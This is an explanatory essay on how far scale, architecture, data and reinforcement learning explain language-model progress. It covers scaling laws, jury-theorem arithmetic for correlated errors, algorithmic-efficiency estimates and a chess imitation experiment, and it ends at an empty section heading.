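# Scale versus architecture in explaining language-model performance: the "many noisy voters" picture and its limits

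## What the noisy-voters picture says, and the arithmetic of voting

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text, and by doing this repeatedly it can write whole essays or computer programs. Researchers disagree about why the best models do this so well. One explanation is their size. On this view, a big model contains many rough estimates whose errors mostly cancel, as individual errors do in a large opinion poll, so it produces accurate answers with little sophisticated reasoning. "Noisy voters" is a loose description of this view, not the name of a particular theory. Other researchers give more of the credit to the models' design or the text they learn from, and some argue that the models do work out answers in stages.

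### How a transformer predicts the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, at first for translation. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a small sub-network then transforms the result.

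A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. In the notation of Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, if h_l is the vector after layer l, then

h_l = h_(l−1) + Δh_l

where Δh_l is that layer's update. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The number of layers is the network's depth, and the length of the vector is its width.

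The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does. According to Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, their number is roughly 12 times the depth times the square of the width, so a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which is the average error of the model's next-word predictions. Chang's lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, define the loss as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 for that word, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

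The program writes by picking a token according to the probabilities, appending it to the text and running the whole network again. Each prediction therefore uses what the model has already written, so the model can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and build on them before it answers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, note that such steps greatly improve results on multi-step mathematics and that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" can elicit them. They leave open whether the models are reasoning step by step or exploiting surface patterns from training. Either way, this matters for the noisy-voters picture because even a network whose layers only averaged could, in principle, build one result on another by writing the first one down.

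### The scaling formula

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the loss of transformers falls in a regular way as the models, their training data and the computation spent on them grow. Two years later a DeepMind study, usually called Chinchilla after one of its models, gave the relation what is now its standard form:

L = c_N/N^a + c_D/D^b + L_0

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers obtain c_N, c_D, a, b and L_0 by fitting the formula to the measured losses of many trained models. The term with N is the error from the model's limited size, which would remain even with unlimited text. The term with D is the error from limited training. L_0 is a floor that no model can get below, because language is partly unpredictable. After "She opened the", for example, a door, a letter and a meeting are all reasonable. The forum post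 *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* gives the floor in the Chinchilla fit as 1.69, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 18% for the word that actually comes next.

Liu gives the fitted exponents as a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28. Because these exponents are small, halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text. The returns have been predictable, though. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's performance from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its computation.

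The formula has no term for architecture, though this record encourages the belief that size explains performance. Researchers fit its constants to one network design and one kind of text, and a better design or cleaner text would change them. A good fit therefore cannot show how much of a model's performance comes from scale and how much from everything else. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay about the main training phase, adds that how faithfully a model captures its data depends on its capacity, how well signals travel through the network, and how well the training algorithm can shape the parameters. The formula also doesn't describe what happens between the layers as the loss falls. And because the loss is an average over every word of ordinary text, a model with a low loss can still answer a hard question wrongly.

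### Three claims in one picture

The noisy-voters picture runs together a claim about credit, a claim about mechanism and a claim about reliability.

The credit claim is that scale (computation, parameters and the amount of training data) accounts for most of the success of language models, and that architecture and the choice of data account for little. This is a claim about history, to be tested by comparing models of different sizes and designs.

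The mechanism claim is that the models compute by ensemble averaging, in which many similar components each estimate the same thing and their errors partly cancel when the estimates are added. The alternative is compositional computation, in which later steps use the results of earlier steps to work out something new. For example, to name the capital of the country where Mount Kilimanjaro stands, a compositional process first finds Tanzania and then looks up its capital, Dodoma. A process that only pooled associations with "Kilimanjaro" and "capital" might produce the more famous Dar es Salaam, but it might also produce Dodoma, so a right answer alone does not reveal the mechanism.

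The reliability claim is that averaging makes the answers trustworthy, whether the averaging happens inside one large model or across many answers.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Scale might deserve the credit because bigger networks have room for more steps of real computation. Averaging might be the mechanism and still count against the credit claim, since Liu and colleagues trace it to the residual connection, the design feature by which each layer adds to a running sum. On their account, an architectural choice allows extra layers to help. They are the clearest defenders of the mechanism claim, citing their finding that one part of the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth, but that finding does not commit them to the reliability claim. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between estimates, so a model could average very well and still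 repeat a mistake that all its estimates share.

### Who the voters are

"Voters" here may mean the layers of a network, the writers of its training text, or a set of separate answers. The arithmetic is similar in all three cases, but the evidence differs.

Layers vote only in a loose sense. Each one adds an update to the residual stream, and if the updates were estimates of the same quantity with independent errors, the variance of their average would be inversely proportional to the number of layers. Independence is far from obvious, though, because each layer receives the sum of everything before it and all the layers are trained together.

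*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, an online essay, compares the writers of a model's training text to the crowd at a 1906 fair, where Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The essay explains that the visitors knew oxen, so their errors were random noise without a systematic bias, and pooling the guesses removed the noise. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned from millions of writers could be more accurate than most of them.

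*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* describes trained models as approximators of the data distribution, which means that they learn how often each continuation occurs. Training does not take a median, so the comparison needs some care. Suppose 60% of writers give the right date for a battle and 40% give one particular wrong date. A model that matched the text perfectly would give the right date a probability of 60%, and an answer drawn at random from it would be right no more often than a randomly chosen writer. Something like a vote happens only when the program picks the most likely answer, and that answer will be wrong if most writers have copied the same myth.

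Votes can be counted only when the voters are separate answers. A user can ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, or can poll several different models. The classical theory of voting applies almost directly to both methods, and it is mainly relevant to the reliability claim. For the mechanism claim, it shows only what averaging could achieve if it took place, and it does not address the question of credit.

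### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theory goes back to the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, who in 1785 asked how the reliability of a majority verdict depends on the size of the jury. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists the theory's assumptions. There are exactly two options, and each voter chooses one. All voters are equally competent, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. They vote without influence from one another or any outside source. Under these conditions, a larger jury (of odd size) is always more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the jury grows.

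The effect is strong even in small groups. If each voter is right 70% of the time, three independent voters produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and eleven do so about 92% of the time. Accuracy rises because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near 70% as more people vote, and a majority needs only more than half.

By the same law, adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the share of correct votes settles near 40% as the group grows. The majority is then right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% with 101. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found both effects in language models. On physics questions from a multiple-choice benchmark, extra votes improved the results on easy questions and worsened them on difficult ones.

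When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and splits the other 60% evenly among six wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 10%, so the right answer is still the most common. If instead 45% of the model's answers agree on a single wrong answer, that answer wins. Karge states the general condition for independent voters, which is that on average they must favour the true option over every other option by some fixed margin. The result therefore depends on both how often the voters err and whether they make the same mistakes.

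A split vote is not a sign that the method has failed. Eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time will disagree in 98% of cases, which is more often than their majority is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that disagreement is more common than a correct majority in any large enough panel whose members are each right less than 80% of the time. Unanimity is more ambiguous, since it can come from competence or from a shared mistake.

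### When voters share their errors

Philosophers have attacked the assumption of independence more than any other. Voters who never meet can still fail to be independent because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, their judgments can have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses, speak the same language and share hypotheses about how the world works. If one juror is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other jurors are more likely to be wrong too.

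A short calculation gives the cost. Let N now stand for the number of voters, p for the probability that each is right, and r for the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means that knowing whether one voter was right says nothing about the other and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. Score each vote as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The derivation in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs as follows. Each score has variance p(1−p), and there are N of them. Each ordered pair of different voters adds a covariance of r·p(1−p), and there are N(N−1) such pairs. Adding these up and dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

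p(1−p)/N × (1 + (N−1)r)

With r = 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as voters join. With any positive r, it never falls below p(1−p)r, however large the panel. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against relying on bigger panels of language models. Suppose a hundred voters are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of under 5 percentage points. If r = 0.2, the standard deviation is about 21 points, and the majority can easily be wrong on a bad question.

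One can also ask how many independent voters would give the same variance. The answer is the effective number of voters:

N / (1 + (N−1)r)

A hundred voters with r = 0.2 are worth about five. For a very large panel the effective number approaches 1/r, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, so that at a correlation of 0.1 a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent members. Most of the loss comes early:

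| Correlation r | 10 voters | 100 voters | 1,000 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Karge illustrates correlation between voters with an opinion leader who is exactly as competent as they are. If each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise decides alone, the correlation between two voters is π². Even a correlation of 0.2 therefore corresponds to each voter copying the leader about 45% of the time.

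The effective number does not reliably predict how often the majority will be right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to make such a forecast with a normal approximation, which gives about 83% for a hundred voters at 70% and r = 0.2. In the opinion-leader example, however, the majority is right only about 70% of the time, no more often than one voter alone. When the leader is wrong, each voter's chance of being right drops to about 39%, so the majority of a hundred is nearly always wrong too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten automated judges by prompting five language models in two ways each. They found that the judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. They also warn that this number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

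A theorem in *Odds Law* gives the accuracy of a very large panel. If the voters are independent once everything they have in common on a given question is held fixed, the majority's error rate approaches the fraction of questions on which those shared circumstances push each voter's chance of being right below one half. In one invented panel, members are right 90% of the time on half of all questions and 60% of the time on the rest. In another, they are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 30% of the time on the remaining tenth. Members of both panels average 75%, and the correlation between voters is 0.12 in both, so the panels' effective numbers are identical at every size. Yet as voters are added, the first panel's error rate approaches zero, because its members are more likely to be right than wrong on every question, while the second's approaches 10%.

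The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difficulty the tension between independence and competence. To make independence believable, we have to hold fixed the causes that affect all voters, which means looking at one specific kind of case at a time. But in some kinds of case, such as trials where a lying witness looks honest, most people are wrong more often than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) accept this and prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups.

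Repeated samples from a single model are independent given the question, because every run starts afresh from the same probabilities. But if the model has a 30% chance of being right on that question and a 70% chance of making one particular mistake, a majority vote over a thousand samples will almost certainly pick the mistake. Several different models might do better, provided that they go wrong on different questions. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) casts doubt on that condition, since developers train the models on overlapping text towards similar goals. It contrasts them with human crowds, whose members draw on varied experience, though Dietrich and Spiekermann regard independence among human voters as "notoriously violated" too. For layers, writers and whole models alike, the reliability claim depends on how close the errors are to being independent and on which questions the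 voters go wrong together, both of which have to be measured.

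## How much progress came from scale, architecture and data

To test the claim that scale contributed far more to progress than architecture or data, researchers have trained old designs beside new ones, compared hundreds of released models statistically, and paired one year's training methods with another year's datasets. These studies measure what goes into a model and how well it performs. They don't establish how the model computes its answers or how far people should trust them.

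### From *The Bitter Lesson* to Chinchilla

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known statement of the scale view, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers work as though the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building human knowledge into a program is one of the few ways to improve it. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available. His conclusion leaves plenty of room for good design, because an architecture that makes better use of extra computation is the sort of method he recommends.

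Training a model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed computing budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues, who published OpenAI's scaling laws in 2020, advised favouring the larger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula from the 2020 results under which a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 advice to the small size of the test models, a miscount of their parameters and an unsuitable setting for the start of training.

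The correction required no new architecture or extra computation. Developers could get a better model by dividing the same budget differently, so progress from scale depended partly on discovering how to allocate that budget.

### An estimated 22,000-fold gain

Researchers compare better methods with more computation by expressing both in the same units. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to match the old one. If the old method reaches a certain loss with 100 units of computation and the new method reaches it with 20, the gain is 5. "Method" here covers everything except the amount of computation, including the architecture, the training procedure and the balance between parameters and text.

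In 2024, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from the previous decade. They estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling roughly every eight months. The computation used for training grew even more, by a factor of about 10 million, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* concludes that better methods were less important than scale. Because the two gains multiply, their shares can be compared using logarithms. Methods gained about 4.3 factors of ten and scale about seven, so on these figures scale accounts for a little over 60% of the progress and methods for the rest. This counts against the strong form of the credit claim, that everything except scale matters little.

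Ho and colleagues inferred the gain from the improvement that computation could not explain, much as economists infer technological progress from growth that labour and capital cannot explain. The estimate therefore does not show which methods produced the gain.

### Training old designs beside new ones

If a long series of inventions had made training 22,000 times more efficient, removing them from a modern model should make training thousands of times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much computation the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

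The effects were small. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a 1.17-fold gain. The largest single gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the change from the older type of network to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare estimating each change separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate the importance of the modern engine. Even after they added published estimates for other changes, such as better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total gain was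 less than 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains depend on scale by training transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and comparing how much computation each needed. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is the older type of network, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the lower loss of 4.4.

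In the fitted curves, the losses of the transformer and the LSTM both approach a floor of about 1.9. The part of the loss above that floor falls as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is the computation. Halving that part takes about 1,700 times as much computation for the transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM, so each halving multiplies the transformer's advantage in computation by about 18. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, close to that of the modern one, so those improvements reduce the computation needed by about the same factor at every scale.

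A method whose compute-equivalent gain grows with computation is scale-dependent. Chinchilla's advice is scale-dependent too, because Kaplan's recipe goes further wrong as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and obtained this breakdown:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
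| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total reconstructed gain. That total is about 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, and the difference could come from better data, inventions the experiments missed, or errors in the curves.

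Almost all of this is extrapolation. The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest runs used on the order of 10^17 operations. The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger, so small errors in the exponents can greatly change the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The total also differs between versions of the work, and a conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives 6,930. The results may also understate how well LSTMs can perform, since few researchers have studied how to scale them and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers.

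Ho, whose own estimate the argument challenges, accepts much of it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho gives "quite a bit of weight" to scale-dependence but objects to extrapolating so far and relying on one paper. It is also uncertain which changes depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only some of the network's sub-networks, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found gains of about 7-fold and 20-fold, which kept growing with computation. The widening gap between LSTMs and transformers is therefore much better supported than any figure for the total.

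### Why the credit has no single division

The question "scale or architecture?" has more than one correct answer when an architecture's advantage grows with scale. Suppose researchers invent a new design and also increase their training computation from 1 unit to 1,000. The table measures each possible model's quality by the computation the old design would need to match it.

| | Budget of 1 | Budget of 1,000 |
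|---|---|---|
| Old design | 1 | 1,000 |
| New design | 10 | 100,000 |

The new design improves performance 10-fold on the small budget and 100-fold on the large one. Changing both the design and the budget gives a 100,000-fold improvement, or five factors of ten. If researchers change the design first, they gain one factor of ten from the design and then four from the budget, so architecture accounts for 20% of the progress. If they raise the budget first, they gain three factors from the budget and then two from the design, so architecture accounts for 40%, even though the first and last models are the same. The shares differ because one factor of ten appears only when the new design and the large budget are combined, and no measurement can assign it to one of them. The order would not matter if the design gave a 10-fold improvement on both budgets.

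The same ambiguity affects estimates of progress over time. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes supposes that the transformer is N times more efficient than the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 10N times more efficient at 2025 budgets. If developers had done nothing in between but train larger transformers, the usual method of estimation would still show a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The estimate depends just as much on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary transformers, over which they are assumed to have a fixed twofold advantage.

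The transformer and the growth in computation therefore each made the other more valuable. At the smallest computing budgets in these experiments, the transformer was a modest improvement. At 2023 budgets, if the extrapolation is even roughly right, developers who had stayed with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more computation to get the same result.

### Differences between released models

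A different approach is to compare the models that companies have actually released. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They asked how far computation explains the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and how far the explanation lies in techniques that only one developer has. Their regression has the form

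ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(computation) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the model's score after a correction for guessing. The period term captures progress that the whole field shares, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage (the "secret sauce"), and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times the computation multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. That would lift a model from 50% to about 69%.

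Across all 809 models, computation explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explains about 14%. Another 47% is residual, meaning the regression's factors don't account for it. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues conclude that computation explains 80–90% of performance differences. They base this on breakdowns such as their comparison of the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85% while training computation grew about 5,000-fold. On the regression's scale, the total improvement was 2.5. Computation contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3. The residual lowered the total by 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B was for a Meta model.

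This figure depends on some rough inputs. OpenAI has not published the computation used for GPT-4.5, so Mertens and colleagues took an estimate from a website that tracks AI models. They repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that computation dominates. Using a single value of β for all models matters more. When they fitted the larger half of the major developers' models separately, β fell to 0.47. With that value, a 5,000-fold increase in computation would contribute about 1.7 of the 2.5, or around two thirds of the improvement instead of more than all of it.

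A more basic limit is that nearly every language model released since late 2022 is a transformer, so the architecture they share cannot explain the differences between them, even if it helps them all a great deal. The regression supports the claim that companies now reach the frontier mainly by using more computation, but it cannot show that architecture matters little.

Methods matter far more away from the frontier. DeepSeek's models got about 2.3 times as much out of each unit of computation as small developers' models did, and Microsoft's got about 60 times as much. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. The computation major developers needed for a corrected score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, or nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers.

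Some of this efficiency may come from scale. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, and researchers usually count only the computation used to train the small model. Epoch AI's Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model called BERT with about 3% of its training computation. That 3% doesn't include the computation used to train BERT, whose output DistilBERT learned from.

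### The share that belongs to data

The amount of training text is part of scale, but its quality, meaning how the text is chosen and prepared, is a rival explanation for progress. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data deserves most of the credit usually given to algorithms. Part of the evidence is that Scale AI and Surge AI, which mainly label data for AI laboratories, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge also observes that better data is partly data better targeted at the tasks people measure. The older Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than the newer Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. A new dataset can therefore greatly improve results on the measured tasks without teaching a model more overall.

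The most direct experiment came a year later, in an article by Patel and Han for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and included the architecture as well as settings such as the optimizer and the learning rate. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to filter a much larger web crawl. Patel and Han trained every recipe on every dataset, 49 combinations in all, and ran further experiments at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy sets of questions rather than by loss, which depends on the text used to measure it.

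At the largest budget, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Most of the gain from data probably came from the quality of the text rather than its quantity, since even OpenWebText had about 9 billion tokens. A run of 10^19 operations needs only about 6 billion by Chinchilla's usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because the sum of one fixed effect per recipe and one per dataset accounts for 88% of the variation in the grid's scores. Measured in computation, though, the gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44-fold, but the joint improvement they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, multiplying separate gains overstates their combined effect.

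Byrnes had earlier guessed at a similar division. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, and a program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better engineering and 8 from better data. The agreement is only suggestive, since the breakdown is a guess, but both cases concern small models judged on general questions.

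Patel and Han give reasons not to apply their ratio to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose carefully what it learns. A large one can absorb huge amounts of mediocre text, and strict filtering might leave too little for it to train on. In support, Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when computation was limited but became harmful with enough of it. The results also depend on the tests used. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse on these English question sets than models trained on the older OpenWebText, but they might do better on a test of programming.

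They also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure of what model research has achieved. As models and clusters of chips grow, training tends to break down because the corrections to the parameters become far too large or shrink to almost nothing, memory runs out, or training becomes impossibly slow. Much research on architecture and engineering has aimed to solve these problems. A stabilising change might save no computation in a run of 10^19 operations but be essential in one a million times larger. Its benefit would not show up in a small experiment, and a comparison of finished models would attribute it to computation.

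### The dispute over future progress

Scale-dependence matters in the debate about what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Some forecasters expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors without more chips. They judge its likelihood partly by how fast algorithms have improved. If much of that improvement came from using old inventions with more computation, it would slow down once the supply of computation stopped growing. Ho considers such an explosion less likely for this reason, though still possible.

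Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small. Its size depends on how much compute budgets grew between the invention of a method and the measurement of its benefit. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it should instead test the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5. A company that measures progress every year, or every few months, would therefore overstate it only slightly, while an estimate that runs from the LSTMs of 2012 to the transformers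 of 2023 would overstate it far more. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle this.

Byrnes doubts that the companies' figures measure better learning methods. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's correction, all improvements to the core learning method since 2018 probably amount to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had estimated about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of new bottlenecks, and then gets back to 60%. It might report a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms, although it has only regained its earlier efficiency. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, offers this explanation tentatively. It is partly compatible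 with Davidson's position, because Davidson's correction removes the effect of larger budgets but not the gains that a company has put in the wrong category.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to research under a fixed computing budget. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate the pessimistic case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and further improvements then have no effect unless T also grows. But they point out that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. Laboratories that expected no more computation would have a reason to look for methods that work well without it. Forethought adds that larger budgets may make new kinds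 of improvement possible, so if an intelligence explosion began with much more computation than is used today, there might be more improvements left to discover than the historical record suggests.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

All these accounts are weakest on the most recent progress because they deal mainly with pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, and much of this later training now uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This is how reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought before they answer.

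Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave this phase out. Mertens and colleagues removed ten reasoning models from their data because they had no figures for the computation these models use while reasoning. When they put them back, computation remained the most important factor at the frontier, but its share fell. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and note that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

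Those gains seem to be large. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so its progress over 18 months came entirely from later training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, with later training included, the computation needed to match an earlier model's ability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 3 a year in Ho's study of pretraining. The higher figures describe catching up with earlier models, which is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation.

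Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify as either scale or method. It changed how developers train models, but SemiAnalysis attributes the later gains to using more computation for it. Its benefits may depend on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought reports that small models level off much lower than large ones. It considers strong scale-dependence likely but knows of no experiment that measures it as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. Such an experiment would be hard to design, because the result would also depend on the earlier pretraining and data.

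## What theory predicts about averaging and step-by-step computation

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a program that learns to imitate people can do better than the best of them. In its model, the training data records what a group of experts did in many situations, with a randomly chosen expert acting each time. A network that fits this record perfectly learns the average of the experts' probabilities of choosing each action.

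Drawing answers at random from the network's probabilities gives an expected score no better than the mean of the experts' scores. The gain comes from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likely answers. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 60% and 40% stay the same at a temperature of 1, but become about 98% and 2% at 0.1. At temperatures close to zero, the program almost always gives the experts' most common answer, so a low temperature works like a majority vote.

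Suppose three chess players each find the best move in two of three positions and blunder in the third. The table shows how many of them play the best move in each position, and how a model trained on their games does at a low temperature.

| Blunders | Position A | Position B | Position C | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player blunders in a different position | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
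| Two make the same blunder in A, the third blunders in C | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All make the same blunder in A | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The players are equally good in every row, and at a temperature of 1 the model would match them. Lowering the temperature improves the model's score only when the players make their errors in different positions. In the second row, a lower temperature corrects the model's play in position C but also removes its one-in-three chance of playing position A correctly.

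A vote can even select a move that no player prefers. If one player chooses the best move 45% of the time and a bad move 55% of the time, and another does the same with a different bad move, the averaged probabilities are 45% for the best move and 27.5% for each bad one.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on 50-million-parameter transformers that learned chess from the written moves of Lichess games, without seeing a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained only on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about a 1,500 level. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass that level.

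Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play sensibly until they blunder, and blunder at different moments. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed because stronger players' choices vary less. They did find less variety in its training games, but they could measure it only in positions that occur often. Three networks are also too few to establish a rule.

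The experiment supports the reliability claim where errors are uncorrelated, but it leaves the mechanism claim open. After about move 15 nearly every position is new, so there are usually no recorded votes to count, and the network has to relate the position to others it has learned from. The theory does not explain how it does this. Zhang and colleagues present the result as error removal, not as evidence of new abstract reasoning.

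### Choosing experts and combining what they know

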